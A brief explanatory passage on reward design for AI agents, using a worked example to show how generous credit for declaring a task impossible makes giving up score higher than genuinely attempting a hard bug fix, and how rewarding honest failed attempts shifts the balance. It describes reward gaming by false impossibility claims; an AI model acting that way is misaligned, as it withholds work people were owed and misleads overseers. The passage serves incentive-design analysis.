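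If an agent gets too much credit for declaring a task impossible, it may do better by giving up on a hard task than by attempting it. For example, if fixing a bug earns 1, declaring it impossible to fix earns 0.5, and an honest failed attempt earns 0, an agent with a 40% chance of success would average 0.4 by trying and get 0.5 by giving up. The overseer could also give 0.5 for admitting failure after a real attempt. That would raise the average for trying to 0.7, but the overseer would then have to check that the attempt took place.
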